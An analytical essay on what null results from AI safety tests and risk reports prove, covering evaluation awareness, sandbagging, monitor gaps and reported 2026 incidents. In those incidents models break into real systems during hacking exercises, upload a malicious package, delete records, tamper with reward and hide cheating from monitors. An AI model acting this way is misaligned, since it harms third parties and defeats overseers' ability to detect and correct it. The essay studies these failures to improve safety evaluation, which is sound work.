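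Editing a model's written reasoning does not affect awareness of being tested that the model never writes down. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other a conversation with a user, and took the difference between them. It then suppressed that pattern while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately in automated audits, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in three tests of more drastic misbehaviour, including blackmail.

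The near-zero rates are less reassuring because the suppression was incomplete. On the blackmail test, it almost eliminated verbalised awareness, but unverbalised awareness remained fairly common. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation for the rise in cooperation with misuse. Wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case it would do the same in real use. Suppression can also damage a model's abilities, and a less capable model may be worse at deception. But suppressing unrelated patterns had much smaller effects in Anthropic's control experiments, so general damage probably does not explain the rise.

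Outside testers usually cannot run these experiments, which require access to a model's reasoning or internal activity. Apollo wants developers to give outside evaluators the same access as their own staff, including versions of the model with awareness of being tested suppressed. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from this, but its argument is sound, because a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot find out whether that awareness changed them.

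### Scoring errors in both directions

A scheming test can mislead even if awareness of the test has no effect on the model. One team used other researchers' rebuilt version of Apollo's tests to compare how models behaved when told they were being evaluated and when told they were in real use. An automated scorer indicated that OpenAI's o1 behaved far worse when told it was in real use. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the scorer had treated an empty starting file as a violation before the model had done anything, and that 676 of the 712 affected runs were false alarms. The difference disappeared after the correction.

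A related scorer made the opposite mistake. In another scenario, the models learned of a plan to deploy a harmful AI system. The scorer counted only secret action, so it recorded a response from Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 percent of 60 runs, although the model responded in all of them, usually by objecting openly. Opus did rarely act in secret, but the scorer did not distinguish a model that objected openly from one that did nothing.

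A tester can also miss deception by monitoring only the model's actions. AISI found that monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning.

### Awareness without a motive

Evaluation awareness is not itself evidence of deception. Any capable model may notice that a scenario is implausible, and an honest one will behave the same way afterwards. Awareness affects the likelihood ratio because it makes a deceptive model more likely to pass. At worst, this makes a null result uninformative and leaves the risk at the prior, so if the prior probability of deception is very low, the risk stays low even if the model recognises every test.

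That reasoning covers deliberate deception, but a model with no hidden aim may also behave better in tests. Training rewards a model for whatever its graders approve of, so the model may learn to look for signs of a grader. Apollo reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to seek reward, and asked whether the decline in visible misbehaviour means that models are becoming aligned or only better at doing what they believe graders want. A reward-seeking model with no plan to mislead anyone might behave well in every test and still harm users through carelessness when it saw no sign of a grader.

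The effect seems to vary between models and tests. It was large for o3, but in the rebuilt scheming tests, telling models that their actions were being logged and reviewed led them to mention evaluation in 60 to 87 percent of runs but did not change how they acted.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment, where nothing it does matters. Suppressing that belief might make the misbehaviour go away.

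## The argument from no observed misalignment in Anthropic's 2026 risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", largely because it had looked for severe misalignment and found none. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The company worries that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research, hide a backdoor in code to help a later model, or copy itself to computers outside the company. The report lists eight such routes to catastrophe.

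### The steps of the argument

Reduced to its main line, the argument has four steps:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.
2. A severely misaligned model without those capabilities would have given itself away in training, testing or internal use.
3. Anthropic saw no such misalignment in these models, or in earlier ones that it trained in similar ways.
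4. Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is therefore very unlikely, and the risk is low.

Anthropic does not list the second step as a claim of its own, but several of its claims depend on it.

Anthropic calls misalignment *severe* if it could contribute to one of the eight routes, *pervasive* if it affects a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, and claims only that the expected harm is low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would pass every test and misbehave widely afterwards, so it is little reassurance that its misalignment counts as context-dependent.

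The table matches the main claims to the parts of a risk estimate.

| Anthropic's claim | What it contributes | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Sensitivity | Tests of how well models can hide what they think and do |
| 3.1. Experience with earlier models is reassuring | Prior | Nobody saw severe misalignment in them |
| 3.2. Deliberately bad training gives obvious results | Prior and sensitivity | Models that Anthropic made misaligned on purpose were not subtle |
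| 3.3. The actual training probably did not cause severe misalignment | Prior | Review of the training process |
| 3.4. The alignment assessment found none | The null result | Audits before release and early internal use |
| 5 and 6. Safeguards would probably limit the harm | Harm if the conclusion is wrong | Monitoring and security |

Claim 3.1 also rests partly on a null result, since Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in earlier models only if those models could not hide it. The evidence for both Claim 3.1 and Claim 3.4 could therefore miss hidden misalignment. The earlier models were less capable and probably worse at hiding misalignment, which makes the null results somewhat stronger evidence about those models but weaker evidence about a more capable one.

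### Where the sensitivity comes from

Between February and August 2026, Anthropic moved the premise about concealment from third to first in its list of claims. In the February *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the claim was "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on opaque reasoning, secret keeping and careful action. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that many of the other claims would fail if this premise were false.

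The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly on four kinds of capability evaluation. They struggle to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, to keep a secret out of that reasoning, to disguise a harmful action, and to misbehave only on well-chosen occasions. The sensitivity of the search for misalignment therefore depends on the null result of a separate search for the ability to hide it.

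This second search is weakest when the model is scheming, which is when Anthropic most needs it. Unlike an honest model, a scheming model has strong reason to hide how well it can conceal things.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are severely misaligned, and a fifth of the misaligned models and a fifth of the rest have strong covert capabilities. Capability tests detect these capabilities in 90 percent of the honest models that have them but in none of the misaligned ones. Of the 838 models that pass, 38 have covert capabilities, so a developer could truthfully report that such capabilities are unlikely, at 4.5 percent. Among the misaligned models, the figure is still 20 percent. If an audit then catches 95 percent of the misaligned models without covert capabilities but none of those with them, 24 of the 762 remaining models are misaligned, or 3.1 percent. A developer who applied the 4.5 percent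 figure to the misaligned models would have estimated that only 1.2 percent of the remaining models were misaligned.

The example makes the extreme assumption that the model sandbags perfectly. Anthropic can also compare a model with its predecessors, and if they were all bad at hiding, a sudden skill at it would be surprising. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, although he doubts the value of the evidence for it. He also argues that evaluation awareness undermines an assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the same point about conditional probability.

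Some of the supporting evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and older models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring of internal use. The models did not mention some serious ones, including simple ways to switch the monitoring off. A model would leave these out if it had not thought of them, but also if it planned to use them.

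The premise may also not stay true for long. OpenAI's Astra could already hide most of its deliberate wrong answers from a monitor when told to. Astra is another company's model, but it has a skill that Claim 1 assumes Anthropic's models lack.

Anthropic has a few planted cases. For one of them, it trained a model on 80 environments that reward cheating, then tested it in simulated hacking scenarios. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems, and that it would tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as bad in the same scenarios. This shows that the scenarios can be used to detect an openly reward-seeking model, but detecting one planted case once establishes with 95 percent confidence only that their sensitivity is above 5 percent.

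Another of these models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to chase reward, gave less encouraging results, which are described in the August report. On one set of impossible programming tasks, it cheated much less when the prompt presented the exercise as a test for cheating, and its reasoning described not cheating as the desired behaviour there. According to Mowshowitz, it often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor when told that someone would check. Nobody trained it to scheme against auditors, so models seem to develop the ability to behave well for a test fairly easily.

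### Safeguards that fail together

Anthropic estimates the risk from each type of misalignment by multiplying its probability, the harm it would be expected to do, and the share of that harm that would get past the safeguards. This arithmetic is correct as long as that share is estimated on the assumption that the misalignment exists and nobody noticed it.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is wrong. If it is right, the chance of unnoticed misalignment is 1 percent and a tenth of the harm gets through. If it is wrong, the chance of unnoticed misalignment is 10 percent and nine tenths of the harm gets through. Given the initial 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is wrong, an average of 18 percent of the harm gets through. If unnoticed misalignment exists, however, the chance that Claim 1 is wrong rises to 53 percent, and the average share of harm that gets through rises to 52 percent.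 Using the 18 percent figure would therefore understate the risk by a factor of almost three.

Mowshowitz makes this objection to Claim 6, in which Anthropic says that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. He argues that such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so Anthropic would probably not have mitigated it either. Anthropic has modest confidence in this claim and relies more on such misalignment being unlikely.

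For the other types, Anthropic expects that a harmful model would need several attempts, and that monitors would see many of them and catch at least one. Its main monitors are older Claude models that read the records of internal use. One covers most written reasoning from the most common programming set-ups. Another reads a 25 percent sample of exchanges in which the model might take an impactful action. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also discarded most of the genuine positives. Researchers read around 50 cases a week.

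Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in detection. It could then exploit the same gap on every attempt, whereas repeated attempts would soon expose it if detection failed at random.

### Break-ins during hacking exercises

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems while the company was testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes four incidents involving seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All took place in capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic gets from one outside supplier and regularly runs before releasing a model. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were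 off limits.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, for its fictional target to install. It first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

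In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic had never seen misalignment this severe in its models, and it wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" about it. The failure is especially awkward because the incidents happened during pre-release testing and the evidence was in Anthropic's own records, for about seven months in the case of Opus 4.6.

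### Two searches through the transcripts

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents until OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then scanned, by its own count, roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, put the number of runs at 141,006 in a letter that asked Anthropic whether it could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

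The first scan did not cover all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find them, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6. Because the first scan never examined those runs, the evidence for them was missing rather than negative, in the forensic terms of Thompson and Scurich.

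Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

This null result is much more informative than the one in July, because the four incidents served as planted cases. Finding all four shows with 95 percent confidence that the search's sensitivity is above 47 percent. Even that bound is generous, since Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. Searching 481 million transcripts instead of 141,000 does not raise the sensitivity, because if the first stage discards a certain kind of incident, it will do so at either scale.

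### The missing test

The three incidents from the first scan involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If testers had run 1,000 exercises from the same mix, they would have had only a 4 percent chance of seeing such a run. But the rate depends heavily on the situation, so this low chance doesn't by itself show that the audits were too small.

In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 13 runs would give a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about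 80 percent of the time, so two runs would probably have been enough to see one.

Anthropic writes that it had not run any hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope. Running the existing tests more times would not have filled this gap.

The incidents also weaken the step from Claim 1 to detection. Anthropic defines covert capability as the ability to undermine oversight *intentionally*, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Yet the model's reasoning misled a monitor. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and when Anthropic later tried new monitors on the transcript, the ones that read the model's reasoning accepted this and raised no alarm, though they caught the other two incidents that Anthropic examined in depth. A model may therefore escape a monitor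 without planning to deceive it, if the monitor accepts what the model writes.

It is hard to establish whether Mythos 5 believed it was acting on a real system. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. When Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without context, the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1 percent.

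When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the actions might do real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time. This rose to 27 percent when the model was promised that the operators would not read its answer. Anthropic considers the effect modest, but it is evidence against relying on a model's statements to its overseers.

Anthropic made that mistake in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. Under Claim 1, models are bad at keeping things out of their reasoning, which makes the same kind of inference less risky, but their reasoning can still be inaccurate.

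### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic regards the incidents as serious but narrow. In each, a single copy of Claude kept trying to solve its assigned exercise and did not coordinate with other copies, pursue any further goal or try to hide the evidence. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and had described milder forms of both before. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The models also lacked the safeguards of released versions. Claude Fable 5's filters for cyber misuse would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

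Much of this is a fair defence of the August conclusion. The report concerns models that could deliberately cause a catastrophe, and a model that breaks into a database to win a game falls far short of that. In the report's terms, the incidents are a worse form of *known* misalignment. They give little direct support to the idea that Claude has a hidden aim.

The incidents do affect how likely Anthropic would be to notice a severely misaligned model. Suppose that before July an outside reader thought Anthropic's methods would catch 90 percent of such models, and that the incidents lower this to 60 percent. With a 5 percent prior and no false alarms, the risk that remains after a null result rises from 0.5 to 2.1 percent, even though nobody has found a hidden aim in any model. Anthropic also raised its risk rating, from "very low" to "low", and later attributed this in a system card to increased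 uncertainty after the incident disclosures. But in August it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". As Mowshowitz notes, neither label has a strict definition, so it is hard to tell how large the change was.

The absence of concealment in the four known incidents is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic could check for concealment only in incidents that it found, and in those the model left plenty of traces. If a model had covered its tracks in a fifth incident, the searches might well have missed it, and the known incidents would still show no concealment. The four incidents do show that Claude can do real damage without trying to hide it, which counts a little against a general habit of concealment.

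Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. In every case they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for real systems. The new tests should catch a repeat of the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain, and tests modelled on past incidents cannot measure how often its audits would miss kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

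Anthropic also changed how it monitors its evaluations. In August it acknowledged that its earlier security work had neglected them, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A new classifier now blocks attempts to break out of a test environment and alerts a person. This should improve the detection of incidents more than another round of audits would, because it can flag incidents in transcripts that would otherwise go unread, as those of the first four did.

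### What METR made of the same inference

METR has reviewed Anthropic's case since its first version, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in that report that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", and that this conclusion would carry over to future models within a specified scope.

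For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the same rating but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in its assessment because the model had already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a version of the report from 3 March, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

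METR was right to look for evidence outside the audits, since a record of real use does not depend on a model being fooled by a test. But the lack of major incidents was another null result, and it was unclear how reliably an incident would have been noticed. In January an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems during an evaluation, and nobody knew. This does not contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it shows that for this model "no major incidents" meant none that anyone had noticed.

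METR judged the August report more harshly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

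The doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk concerns the likelihood ratio. If those methods would have produced a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or considerably higher, the rating is very weak evidence that the risk is low. METR could still agree with the rating because it had a separate reason to.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, with far more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

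METR also agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. With this access, METR could find out how much Anthropic's searches overlooked, which the October review could not reveal.

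Anthropic and METR agree on the rating for different reasons, and the difference will matter more as models become more capable. Suppose that after the audits there is still a 2 or 14 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, depending on how sensitive the audits are. If a misaligned model has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe because it isn't capable enough, the risk is 0.002 or 0.014 percent, and a developer can tolerate not knowing which. If a misaligned later model has a 1 in 10 chance, the risk is 0.2 or 1.4 percent, and the sensitivity of the audits matters a great deal. A more capable model will probably also be better at hiding its misalignment from the audits.

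## From a lowered risk estimate to a deployment decision

A negative result from a test with 90 percent sensitivity can lower a 20 percent prior to about 2.4 percent, but a developer cannot tell from that figure alone whether to release the model. A 2.4 percent chance that a model writes convincing spam may be acceptable, while the same chance that it helps someone start an epidemic is not. The decision also depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and how much preventing that harm would cost.

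### The required sensitivity

A simple rule combines these quantities. A developer should release a model without extra safeguards only if

probability of danger × expected harm < cost of the safeguards

The expected harm is the average harm a dangerous model would do without the safeguards. The cost includes money, computing time and the value users lose when a filter blocks a legitimate request. For now, assume the safeguards would prevent all the harm. If the harm is 1,000 units and the cost is 10, the threshold is 10 / 1,000, or 1 percent. At a 2.4 percent risk that the model is dangerous, the expected loss without safeguards is 24 units, which is more than the cost, so the developer should use them. If the cost were 50 units, the threshold would be 5 percent and the same evidence would justify going without them.

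A developer can also work backwards from the threshold to the sensitivity that a null result would need:

required sensitivity = 1 − specificity × (threshold odds / prior odds)

With a 20 percent prior, a 1 percent threshold and perfect specificity, this is 1 − 0.0101 / 0.25, or about 96 percent.

| Threshold | From a 5% prior | From a 20% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No test needed | 79% | 95% |
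| 1% | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 98.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The developer should calculate this before testing, while they can still improve the test or choose another one. Afterwards, they may be tempted to pick a threshold that the result already meets. The calculation also shows how thoroughly the test itself must be checked. To establish a sensitivity of 96 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to find all 74 of 74 planted cases. With a 20 percent prior, a failed search using either the best AuditBench tool, at 58 percent, or the corrected lie-detecting probe, at 73.2 percent, could not justify dropping a safeguard that costs 10 units.

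### When another test is worth running

More testing helps with this decision only if some result would change it. With a 20 percent prior and no test, a developer should adopt the safeguards, which cost 10 units. Suppose a test with 98 percent sensitivity is available. The developer would drop the safeguards after a null result, so dangerous models that the test missed would add 4 units to the expected cost. The test finds something in 19.6 percent of cases, and using the safeguards in those cases adds about 2 units. The expected cost falls from 10 units to about 6, so the test is worth up to 4 units.

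A single test with 90 percent sensitivity is worth nothing here, because the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result. But two such tests whose misses are independent have a combined sensitivity of 99 percent and are together worth about 6 units. Developers should therefore evaluate a testing plan as a whole, since a test that looks useless alone may be valuable when combined with another.

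A weak test can also be useful when the developer has a third option, holding the model back. Suppose the release is worth 30 units and the safeguards prevent only 80 percent of the harm. The developer should then release without safeguards if the estimated risk is below 1.25 percent, release with them if it is between 1.25 and 10 percent, and hold the model back if it is above 10 percent. Starting from a 20 percent prior, a test needs a sensitivity of only 56 percent for a null result to justify release with safeguards, so the 90 percent test is more than sensitive enough.

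### Safeguards without proof of danger

Under this rule, a developer does not need to believe a model is dangerous before adding safeguards. If the threshold is 1 percent, a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous is enough. Developers have reasoned roughly this way in several recent decisions, though without publishing the probabilities.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without having determined that the model required them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the protections. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tasks, and some outside testers found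 it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard for any model that the company has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The protections also had fairly small downsides. The new filters blocked a narrow class of content, at first only about biological weapons, and required a moderate amount of extra computing. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before they became essential, a benefit that the simple rule leaves out. It reserved the right to remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

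OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry anyway. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), said releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

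Some of the results could have been read as null. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the model scored below the median expert's 42 percent, and biosecurity experts found that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months. But OpenAI's earlier models had already been on the verge of the High level, and the company reasoned that several individually minor improvements could together raise a model to that level. In cybersecurity, where the model performed about as well as its predecessor o3, OpenAI accepted the null result and did not treat the model as High.

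A theoretical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, helps explain why it makes sense to act early. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests have a certain detection rate at each point on it. If the rate is constant, the chance that the tests reveal a crossed threshold is

1 − exp(−rate × distance past the threshold)

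If the detection rate were 2 per generation of models, a figure invented for illustration, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching a model half a generation past the threshold. That chance would reach 96 percent only at 1.6 generations past it. A developer that waited for proof of danger could easily release a dangerous model before the tests caught it. Precautionary safeguards provide protection during that interval.

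### Decisions of the same kind in 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again reports no definitive evidence that the model, which is built for programming, had reached that level, and explains that OpenAI "cannot rule out the possibility" that it had. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking benchmarks. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level.

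If a High model must pass every test, failing any one of them has a likelihood ratio of 0, which rules out High. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a model below the High level can also pass. This is a sensible design for a screening test, but it depends on the assumption that passing is necessary, which may not hold. One of the benchmarks covers only web applications, so a model that was bad at attacking those but excellent at attacking operating systems might fail it and still be dangerous.

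The same results cast some doubt on an earlier null result. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough for High. On the benchmark meant to measure consistency, the older model scored 87 percent and the newer one 90. With three runs on each of 34 challenges, the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but a score this close to the newer model's was a weak basis for ruling out High capability.

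Precautionary decisions are easy to misreport as findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported his post alongside the company's more careful wording, but a reader who saw only the post would probably overestimate the chance that the model had reached that level.

Meta used similar language in April 2026 about Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities, and made the release conditional on safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) extended the precaution to cybersecurity. The updated model solved 92.9 percent of the exercises in Cybench, up from 65.4 percent for its predecessor. On two harder tests of attack skills, it succeeded in under 1 percent of attempts, compared with 14.8 and 26.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta concluded that it "cannot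 rule out" the high-risk level without safeguards, although it could have presented the low scores on the harder tests as a null result. Elsewhere the report describes the model as having reached that level, after explaining that it uses both phrases for the same finding. The distinction between reaching a level and being unable to rule it out matters a great deal for estimating the risk, though it hardly affects the choice of safeguards.

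Google DeepMind's (2025) general policy is to apply safeguards as a precaution, before a model reaches the company's capability thresholds. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's precautionary treatment of ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was different because it was based on positive findings. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the system card, the company's scaling policy did not require this restriction. Since the tests had found a dangerous ability, Anthropic did not need to estimate how often they would have missed one. It still had to judge how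 much harm the ability could do and who could use it safely.

### Limited release and monitoring

A limited release reduces the harm a mistake can do and gives the developer another chance to detect danger. After the test with 90 percent sensitivity, the odds of danger were 0.025. Suppose the developer then gives the model to a small group for two months, and monitoring would reveal 70 percent of dangerous models in that time. If nothing turns up, and the test and the monitoring miss dangerous models independently, the odds fall to 0.025 × 0.30 = 0.0075, a probability of about 0.7 percent, which is below the 1 percent threshold.

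How much an uneventful trial should lower the risk estimate depends on who takes part. Companies that a developer has vetted for trustworthiness are unlikely to try to build a weapon, so an uneventful trial with them has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for misuse. It is more informative about accidents and about misbehaviour that the model starts on its own. Meta gave Muse Spark 1.1 to a small set of outside users before the full launch, and OpenAI began with restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra, after the model had passed required alignment tests.

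Monitoring can find behaviour that a short test misses. Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, point out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. They conclude that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, and that testing before release is still necessary but no longer central.

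Nobody can test a model thoroughly on long tasks in a day. Monitoring after release reduces the expected harm if it leads to a quick response. If a developer could stop the misuse after a fifth of the harm had occurred, the harm in the example would fall from 1,000 units to 200. The threshold would rise to 5 percent, and the required sensitivity would fall from 96 to 79 percent. But a single release of a dangerous pathogen could do all its harm before anyone reacted, and a monitor may miss a model that hides its reasoning. For these dangers, a developer can't rely on monitoring to make up for a weak test.

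### From test scores to harm

The rule needs an estimate of expected harm, and capability tests do not measure harm. For its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could help attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at a severe scale". The word "additional" is important, because some attackers would succeed without the model. For misuse, a basic calculation is

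expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

For example, suppose people make one serious attempt at a biological attack while the model is in use, a dangerous model would raise their chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent, and a successful attack would do 100,000 units of harm. The expected harm from a dangerous model is then 1 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000 units, the figure used above.

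Each of these numbers is very uncertain. If all three could be three times too high or too low, the expected harm could be between 37 and 27,000 units. At the low end, the threshold is 27 percent, so a developer with a 20 percent prior needs no test. At the high end, the threshold is 0.04 percent, and the test needs a sensitivity of 99.85 percent. The three errors would probably partly cancel, but even a sixfold error in the expected harm, in either direction, leaves the required sensitivity between 74 and 99.3 percent.

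A capability test mainly helps estimate the second number, the increase in the chance of success, and does so only roughly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of biology tasks, but was slightly less helpful in a trial that measured how much the models helped experts. Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the likely attackers, the capabilities that matter to them, and how those capabilities translate into real-world risk, partly because of restrictions on access to information. OpenAI's simulated networks have a similar weakness, since they lack the active defences an attacker would face at a well-protected company.

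Bova and colleagues considered modelling risk directly but used capability thresholds instead, because data on the resulting harms are scarce. Most developers also use capability thresholds. The conversion is still necessary, though less visible, because whoever sets a threshold has to judge that models below it would do too little harm to justify the safeguards. If that judgement is wrong by a factor of ten, even a very sensitive test will sort models at the wrong level.

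### Does the rule ask too much of developers?

Requiring 96 percent sensitivity need not block useful models, even though hardly any test can demonstrate it, because a developer that falls short can still release the model if it adds safeguards. Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Muse Spark 1.1 were all released with added safeguards.

The objection is stronger if safeguards have larger drawbacks than developers assume. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones and can get in the way of harmless users, who may retry their requests on a weaker model. It also argues that wide access improves security, because its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If so, blocking defensive work is another drawback of the safeguards. This is a good reason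 to estimate the drawbacks carefully. Larger drawbacks would lower the required sensitivity, but they would not make a null result stronger evidence.

The objection is most serious for open weights. The developer can't control downloaded copies, so the release decision is close to a plain yes or no, and a strict requirement could stop a useful release. But the same lack of control raises the expected harm and justifies a stricter requirement.

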